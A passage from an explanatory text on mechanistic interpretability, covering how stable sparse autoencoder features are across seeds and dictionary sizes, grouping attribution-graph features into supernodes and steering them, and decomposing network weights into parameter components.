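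Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. If (1, 0) in the earlier example stands for blue and (0, 1) for square, then (0.6, 0.8) is a "blue square" feature. The larger SAE can learn this feature because its dictionary has room for it and the penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

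To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether these lists made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

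The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so many features contain something that the parts found don't capture. Because the meta-SAE used only the directions, not the network's behaviour, it doesn't show whether later layers use "German" and "scientist" separately when the text mentions Einstein. A researcher could test this by removing the "German" part and checking whether the model can no longer state his nationality but can still state his profession.

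### How many features survive a new random seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, once using the decoder's directions and once using the encoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

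Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Both the model and the dictionary were larger, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of either. Within Pythia, however, overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and increased with longer training.

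These shares are far above chance. Pythia-160M's layers have 768 dimensions, and if 32,000 directions were drawn at random in that space, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. But two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, so shared features need not be identical.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted when the feature would be active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. A single SAE can therefore lack interpretable features that training with another seed would have produced.

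Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, and they mention earlier reports of over 90% overlap between small SAEs trained with this penalty on GPT-2.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma 2, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features were shared. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features another run would find.

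### When a dictionary is unique

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They use a theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, although the order of its features and the scale of their coefficients can vary. The conditions are that no activation has two different descriptions that each use k features or fewer, and that the data contain enough different combinations of features.

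They tested this on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. On activations from real language models, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. That figure is an average over all pairs, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of pairs that pass a threshold, so the two can't be compared directly.

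In the artificial test, the researchers gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of features and the correct k. Nobody knows either number for a language model. The theorem also requires 940,800 examples for the artificial data, and more than 10³⁶⁰ for a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active. The SAEs did well with only 50,000 examples, so recovery can need far fewer than the theorem requires, but the theorem gives no practical assurance about real dictionaries.

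In a related result, Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, every best solution contains the same features. More data can't settle a choice between dictionaries that fit equally well.

### Stable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. This matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same one.

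The researchers removed a random set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more. Descriptions of stable features often mentioned phrases, such as "so as to", while descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word.

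This test measures average performance on ordinary text. A feature that matters a lot on very few inputs would barely affect the average, so an analyst looking for rare behaviour shouldn't discard unstable features on this evidence.

Stability also varied with the type of SAE. All of these had 16,384 features:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
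| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The SAE with a sparsity penalty was the most stable across seeds but explained the least variance. Agreement between seeds therefore does not establish accuracy, since a method can make the same errors on every run.

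Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The researchers also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, as a null model. Very few of those features were stable, so the stable features of the real GPT-2 reflect something it learned. An automated test still gave many of the random model's features good descriptions, so a plausible description alone doesn't show that a feature reflects learning.

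### A fixed plane with movable directions

The unstable features were not random either, since together they occupied much the same part of the activation space for every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAEs often learn the same subspace but different directions within it.

Suppose part of the activations lies in a plane, with the points spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Both can reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two directions at a time. For a point at 30 degrees and a distance of 1 from the centre, both need coefficients of about 1.15 and 0.58.

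Some points have a larger penalty in one SAE than in the other. For example, the coefficients for a point at 0 degrees add up to 1 in one SAE and 2 in the other. But the average penalty around the whole circle is the same for both, so the loss determines the plane but leaves the directions within it to depend on the seed. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the two SAEs have no features in common.

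If the points were bunched at 0, 120 and 240 degrees instead, a dictionary with those directions would have a lower penalty, and both SAEs should find it. Sparsity can determine the directions only if some give a lower penalty than others on the data. Song and colleagues' condition fails in this plane because different pairs of directions can produce the same point when coefficients can be negative, as their theorem allows.

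Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. The 80 reappeared with almost every seed, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show they produce all the unstable features in GPT-2. The real subspace is also much larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable features took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so knowing that a feature lies in that 60% narrows down its direction only a little.

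### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can have the same direction but be active on different inputs, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from one SAE, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the matching feature from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first change.

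In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2, where the dictionary had half as many features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder, but 208 of them failed.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. If the SAEs differed only in their directions within the same subspace, we might expect this to work for many features without a close match. It worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of such pairs in each setting.

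The circle example suggests why. Directions at 60 and 300 degrees can combine to point to 0 degrees, but no fixed weighting of those features has the same effect as the 0-degree feature at every point, because the features switch on and off at different places. So sharing a subspace doesn't make individual features interchangeable. Removing the whole subspace might have the same effect with every seed, but Li didn't test that.

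### A useful description or real units

On one reading, features are a pragmatic decomposition of activations, useful but no more correct than several others. Paulo and Belrose draw this conclusion, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and testing whether each feature is necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour it supposedly explains.

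On the other reading, networks have real units and SAEs find them imperfectly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why these units might not be single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and moving an activation gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday changed the model's output smoothly. SAEs tend to break such shapes into patches, and different seeds can produce different patches. The loop could then be a real unit even though the boundaries between the patches are arbitrary.

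The pragmatic reading would gain support if SAEs that were equally good at reconstructing activations and predicting the effects of interventions kept finding different features, however much data and training they had. The levelling-off at 8% and the lower overlap between larger dictionaries favour this reading, although neither result shows that the differing features predict the effects of interventions equally well. The case for real units would be stronger if the same features, or the same loops and subspaces, kept recurring and had the same effects when removed. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment did recur, and Li's results suggest that some features would have the same effects when removed.

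But comparing seeds leaves the analyst's other choices fixed. All 96 GPT-2 SAEs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. A "blue square" feature might appear in every one of them but disappear from a smaller dictionary, where blue and square would have separate features. The strongest candidates for real units would be features that recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and types of SAE, with the same effects each time. For now, the evidence favours treating most features as parts of a useful description, though some of the stable ones may be real units.

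## Grouping features into supernodes

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to its answer, researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature active on the prompt contributes to the others and to the output. The graph usually has too many features to read one at a time, so researchers sort them into groups called supernodes and treat each group as one step in the computation.

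### How to make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers first replace a model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Its features therefore stand in for the block's computation. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer.

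With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors as separate nodes and fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, but they warn that the two models may reach it by different mechanisms.

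With these parts fixed, each feature contributes to later features in a simple way:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 to the same target. They contribute 2 and 3, so the target's total input is 5, and 40% of it comes from the Texas feature. The target is active if this total exceeds its threshold. These contributions are the graph's edges. They don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, because the method holds attention fixed.

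Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The last step, pruning, keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, it typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the much-studied prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" to investigate two-step reasoning. The first step goes from Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so active features for Texas suggest that the model takes the intermediate step.

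Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made a graph of this prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and kept 1,182 features. For the same prompt and model, a person had already picked out 21 features and sorted them into five supernodes on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a different transcoder and stricter pruning, and started with only 42 features. So the analyst shapes the graph before grouping anything, by choosing a dictionary of features and a pruning threshold, and then decides which features belong together and what to call each group.

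Ameisen and colleagues made these last two decisions by hand. Their model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", and each responded to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. In a prompt about capital letters, the same three features might belong in different groups.

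They sometimes grouped features that were active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects or edges, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". A supernode could include features that mostly represent something else. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode, from a prompt about which sport he plays, contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They tried clustering features automatically by their directions or edges, but "no automated method was sufficient to cover the range of feature groupings required".

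Grouping features by their role on one prompt is reasonable when the question is about that prompt. But if an analyst groups features to illustrate a claim about the mechanism, the resulting diagram isn't independent evidence for that claim.

### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping by comparing what drives each part of the graph and what it affects. Their parts are single MLP neurons, although the method could also use features. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each of the five most likely next tokens. They then group the neurons in four steps:

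1. Compare every pair of neurons by cosine similarity, once for their inputs and once for their outputs, and change any negative value to 0.
2. Combine the two similarities, a and b, into their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b).
3. Average the result over all the prompts on which both neurons survive pruning.
4. Apply spectral clustering to these averages, with a number of clusters chosen by hand.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas their ordinary mean would be 0.5. The choice of mean matters because Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by their causes gives different results from grouping them by their effects. In the earlier four-neuron example, A shared its causes with B and its effects with C. The harmonic mean is 0 for both pairs, so it gives no reason to group A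 with either. The ordinary mean is 0.5 for both, which leaves a tie, and the network doesn't determine which mean the analyst should use.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in advance what makes a good supernode, so they set three standards. A supernode's members should be similar and shouldn't push the output in opposite directions, and the supernodes should be fairly even in size. They measured similarity with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when neurons are about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own.

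On questions about capitals, the chosen method scored 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16, so its clusters were not sharply separate. An analyst who cared only about similarity would have chosen a variant that scored 0.27 with 64 clusters. But that variant's groups were much less even, and 5.2% of the pairs within them had opposite effects on every output, compared with almost none for the chosen method.

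The researchers then used 64 clusters to analyse how Llama 3.1 8B answered the Dallas question. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster to zero usually changed little. But zeroing one that a language model had labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Zeroing another, labelled "Dallas Texas", lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

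They also studied a prompt that led the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of responses. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. Zeroing a cluster of 23 neurons labeled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, although the label suggests the rate should have risen. A cluster can therefore have a large effect even when its label is misleading.

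### Asking a language model to group the features

Patel and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. It first describes each feature based on the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses and five texts that strongly activate it. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It can leave features ungrouped. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one, while a person may need one or two hours.

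The analyst's choices are now in the instructions to GPT-5 mini, which in effect set the resolution of the grouping. The model should "use whichever granularity best explains the model's specific output and prompt", so on the Dallas question it might merge neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate. It should also keep features for a word apart from features that promote saying that word, and drop groups unrelated to the question.

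The researchers tested whether the method finds the intermediate step in 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. It found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and in the last, pruning had left no such features.

This is a good result, but GPT-5 mini had some help. Its prompt included the question and the model's likely answers, and its training data probably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. It was also instructed to keep groups that represent intermediate reasoning steps. However, its instructions were to name groups from the features' descriptions, and switching the groups off lowered the probability of the right answer, while doubling their activations raised it.

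Patel and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a description of each supernode and asked it to pick which one of ten features belonged to that supernode. In a second test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Features per group | Right feature | Right texts |
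|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 11.6 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93% | 83% |
| Random | not given | 22% | 55% |

Both human and automatic groups are clearly more coherent than random ones. But the text scores are almost the same for groups of 4 features and groups of 26, so they are little help in deciding where a group should end. The 93% may also be partly due to easier wrong answers, which came from the features left ungrouped. Once GPT-5 mini has sorted all the relevant features, the leftovers are easier to rule out.

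Coherent groups of features can also fail to reveal the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand for an addition problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems in Gemma. In a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test, but across all the problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred only to digits or symbols in the problem.

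### Grouping by responses to other prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, groups features by how they respond when the prompt changes. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers then record where each feature is most active.

One feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and most active on "the" and "as" in the other prompts. Birardi and Paulo named it "Say (capital)" because "capital" came soon after each of these words. From the Dallas prompt alone, it might have seemed to be a detector for "is".

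Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a broader concept, responding to a relationship, or promoting a word. For example, a feature counts as a word detector if it is most active on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups. For the Dallas question, the rules put 458 features into eight supernodes. About 53% of the prompt's influence on the output passed through these features, compared with 30% for the human annotator's 21 features.

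Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on a few early graphs and then fixed them. Changing any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the roles depend little on the exact cut-offs. The choice of four roles is less well supported. When they clustered the same measurements without using the roles, different methods favoured 8, 10 or 13 groups. They describe their four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

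A supernode's name can also depend on the prompt. In the graph for a similar question about Oakland, "Say (Sacramento)" included 15 of the features that were in "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph. These features may promote state capitals in general, but someone who saw only the Dallas graph might mistake them for features about Austin.

### Whether automation removes the choice

Automation replaces many separate judgements with a few rules, but someone still has to choose those rules. The main choices are the similarity measure and number of clusters in ADAG, the instructions when a language model does the grouping, and the prompts and list of roles in probe prompting. Automation also lets a researcher apply the same rules to thousands of graphs, or change one rule and see which groups remain.

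None of the three papers compares its groups with those of the other two methods on the same graph. Arora and colleagues tested standard clustering algorithms on the same questions about capitals and found that they did worse on all three criteria, but didn't compare which neurons were grouped together. Patel and colleagues ran their method on graphs of neurons made with ADAG's software, but didn't compare the results with ADAG's clusters. All three methods find groups related to Texas, but they don't necessarily draw the same boundaries. ADAG's clusters include one for "Dallas Texas", while probe prompting has separate supernodes for Dallas and Texas. These two methods were applied to different models and grouped different parts, so both may be right about their own graphs.

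The two comparisons with human annotators use the same graphs. Patel and colleagues test how well descriptions fit the groups, and Birardi and Paulo test what happens when researchers intervene on them.

### What steering a supernode shows

Researchers steer a supernode by changing the activations of all its features at once. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of the activations. On the problem 36 + 59, reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so they caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. But the changes were mostly confined to the pathway for the last digit, which is good evidence that the supernode does something specific.

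Birardi and Paulo suppressed one state's features and amplified another's to turn the answer for the first state into the answer for the second. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names. This test is more demanding than checking whether the probability of the right answer falls, because disrupting unrelated features can also cause a fall.

They compared the supernodes with random groups that had the same number of features in each layer but came from outside the relevant supernodes. They also tried the most influential features in each graph, matched to the supernodes' total influence.

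| Questions | Supernodes | Matched random groups | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures are the share of swaps in which the model gave the new answer. For the supernodes, the researchers counted the best of seven combinations, such as state and capital without city. They made three attempts with the random groups and one with the influential features, although they could vary the steering strength in every case. The extra attempts favour the supernodes but probably don't explain the gap for capitals, where the single combination of state and capital worked in 43.6% of swaps. For paintings, the supernodes' advantage over the influential features is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

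With standard settings, the random groups removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of swaps. They did so more often than the supernodes for every type of question except capitals. Researchers who only switch a supernode off therefore need a random control before they attribute the effect to its members. Patel and colleagues report no such control for their steering tests, and Arora and colleagues report none for their main experiments. ADAG's result on the Dallas question is still informative because the answer changed specifically to "Texas".

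Even a successful swap doesn't show that a supernode has the right boundary, because supernodes of very different sizes can succeed. Birardi and Paulo used either the human or the automatic supernodes from the Dallas graph to try to change the model's answers for the 49 other states to Austin. The human supernodes succeeded for 38 states and amplified about four features at a time, while the automatic ones succeeded for 40 and amplified about 97. Shuffling the labels on the human annotator's features made every attempt fail, so it does matter which features go with which concept.

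An earlier version of their experiment supports the same conclusion. It kept the automatic labels but used only the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features, and succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states respectively. The researchers rejected this version as a control because the labels came from their own method. For that reason it shouldn't be used to judge the labels, but it does suggest that many different sets of features can change the answer when the automatic labels are kept.

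Steering can still rule out some groupings. When the target was the founder of Facebook, amplifying 67 features worked for some of the companies tested, but amplifying only the 10 most influential never did. Adding features can also make steering less effective. For books, steering the supernodes for the book and author changed the answer in 67% of swaps, but also steering the supernode for the character cut this to 6%.

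Researchers could test a supernode's boundary more closely by removing its members one at a time and adding the most similar features from outside. If the boundary is right, removing a member should weaken the effect, and adding an outside feature shouldn't strengthen it. None of these experiments tested a supernode this way. Even this test could miss genuine members that duplicate each other, as the three features for "digital" might.

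## Decomposing the weights themselves

An SAE divides a network's activations. An overlapping group of researchers has proposed dividing the weights instead, because that is where training stores what a network has learned. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) first proposed this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Components can share a weight, so if a weight is 3, one component might contribute 2 and another 1. A component can also span several neurons, attention heads or layers.

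Countless sets of vectors add up to the same weights, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- The components must sum to the network's weights.
- On any one input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the output.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be spread across many neurons and layers, but Braun and colleagues expect a single vector to represent the fact. Changing the network's weights along that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the vector should not change the output on any other input.

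### Why divide the weights

The main argument for this approach is that it should avoid the feature splitting seen in SAEs. Suppose a layer applies only one linear map, such as a rotation. Braun and colleagues argue that a dictionary could describe this layer with more and more features, but that splitting weight components would bring no benefit because they must add up to the layer's weights. They also point out that activations are the results of a network's mechanisms, so dividing the activations doesn't directly divide the mechanisms.

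However, the sum requirement can't prevent splitting by itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has a separate component for every input in the training data, which gives the right output on that input alone, and one last component that corrects the sum but is declared unnecessary on every input. This decomposition is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the network works. To rule it out, a method has to test the effect of removing different combinations of components. The three methods differ most in how they do this.

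### An example in small matrices

Braun and colleagues first tested their method on a toy network that squeezes five numbers through two hidden neurons and then tries to recover them. A version with three numbers could have these weights, which we can split by column:

```
[ 1  -0.5   -0.5  ]   [ 1  0  0 ]   [ 0  -0.5   0 ]   [ 0  0  -0.5  ]
[ 0   0.87  -0.87 ] = [ 0  0  0 ] + [ 0   0.87  0 ] + [ 0  0  -0.87 ]
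```

The network multiplies its input by this matrix to get two hidden values. It then multiplies those by the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and replaces negative results with 0. If the input is (1, 0, 0), the hidden values are (1, 0), the results of the second multiplication are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the output is (1, 0, 0), as it should be.

With only the first of the three column matrices, the totals are (1, 0, 0) and the output is the same. Keeping all or part of the other two makes no difference, because they can only push the other totals below zero. So only the first component is necessary for this input, and we can ablate the other two in any combination.

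We could also split the weights by row, which gives one matrix for each hidden neuron. For the input (0, 1, 0), the first row alone gives (0, 0.25, 0.25) and the second alone gives (0, 0.75, 0), so the network needs both. Across the three inputs, taken one at a time, the row split needs five pieces in total and the column split three. The second requirement therefore favours the columns, although there are more columns than neurons. Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would give at most two pieces here.

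### Attribution-based decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025 has three loss terms:

1. The squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights.
2. The difference in output when only the k most important components remain.
3. A penalty on complex components.

For the second term, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's importance on each input. Gradients measure how the output responds to very small changes. The method then keeps the components with the highest estimates and ablates the rest together. The third term favours low-rank matrices. A rank-one matrix, like each column matrix above, responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output.

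On the five-number network and a larger one with 40 numbers and 10 hidden neurons, the components pointed almost exactly along the columns, with average cosine similarities above 0.99, but were 6% to 11% too short. The researchers also trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Each function used several neurons and each neuron helped compute several functions, so no grouping of neurons could have separated the functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function.

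The method would be hard to use on a real network. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and in the toy networks the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. The analyst must also choose k, which means knowing in advance how many mechanisms a network uses at a time.

### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems. It split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes a million.

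They replaced k and the gradient estimates with small networks that predict each piece's causal importance, g, on each input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0, the piece may disappear, stay intact, or end up anywhere in between. If g is 0.95, it can lose at most 5% of its strength. The loss has four terms:

1. The squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the network's weights.
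2. The change in output when the method randomly weakens pieces in every matrix.
3. The same change when it does this in one matrix at a time.
4. The sum of the importances, each raised to a chosen power.

The last term pushes the importances towards 0, while the two before it keep them high wherever removing a piece would change the output. Every piece has a rank of one, so there is no separate penalty on complexity. Removing that penalty also reduced the shrinkage. On the same toy networks, the average cosine similarity was 1.000 and the average lengths were within about 1% of the correct ones.

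The result was less straightforward for the network that computes 100 functions. Both methods split its first matrix, which feeds the neurons, into 100 pieces, one for each function. The earlier method also split the second matrix, which carries the neurons' outputs onwards, into about 100 components, but the new one found 50 pieces that were needed for nearly every input. Bushnaq and colleagues read these as a single component of rank 50. They think the earlier answer came from a badly chosen k, but acknowledge that they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right. The "known" mechanism that the method recovered for this matrix was therefore partly a conclusion from the method itself.

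The number of pieces also depended on the weight of the importance term. When this weight was too low, several pieces of the first matrix responded to the same input. When it was too high, the second matrix split into roughly one piece per function, much like the earlier answer, but the larger output errors gave the researchers a reason to reject that setting. Bushnaq and colleagues reported in 2026 that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped the training from multiplying pieces by slightly negative numbers, so the splitting was mostly due to a flaw in the procedure.

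The results depended little on the random seed in the networks that squeeze numbers through a narrow layer, but they did depend on it in networks that spread the functions over two or three layers.

### Adversarial decomposition

Random ablations can miss the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of pieces, and in each pair one piece adds 3 to an answer's score while the other subtracts 3. Removing all 200 pieces at once, as the attribution-based method would, leaves the score unchanged. Weakening them at random typically shifts the score by about 12. Removing only the 100 pieces that add to the score lowers it by 300.

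The method that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 searches for such combinations. During training, a second optimiser, called the adversary, weakens pieces by varying amounts to change the output as much as possible. The more important a piece is, the less the adversary can weaken it. When the researchers trained without an adversary, they found decompositions in which weakening certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces made the output worse than random guessing.

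The new loss has five terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Change in output under adversarial ablation | 0.5 |
| Change in output under random ablation | 0.5 |
| Sum of the importances | 0.0002 |
| Extra penalty on pieces that many inputs need | 0.0001 |
| Squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the weights | 10,000,000 |

The terms have very different scales, so a large weight doesn't mean a term matters more. Whatever the pieces don't cover goes into a remainder for each matrix, which the method always treats as unimportant and allows the adversary to remove.

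The extra penalty also encourages splitting a rank-one piece that does two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The sum of the importances does not favor separating them. Under the extra penalty, a piece needed for 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,970. If each job gets its own piece and 500 of the tokens, the total falls to 2 × 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,970.

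### Results in a language model

The researchers applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that convert tokens to activations and back, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these had non-negligible average importance, and processing a typical token required 205.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
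|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted equally well. The pieces the method marks as important therefore keep the model working but lose the improvements from most of its training.

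Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders that replaced all four MLP blocks. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to copy each block's output, lost more accuracy for the same number of active parts. But the new method had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than the new method, adding as little as 0.18 to the prediction error, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the new method.

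But those transcoders had learned to work with the original model's activations. When each one received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered, the added error rose to about 3. The parameter components added about the same error in both tests. This may be because a transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP block it replaces and can learn to compensate for particular errors, whereas any sum of parameter components is a set of weights that the original model could have had.

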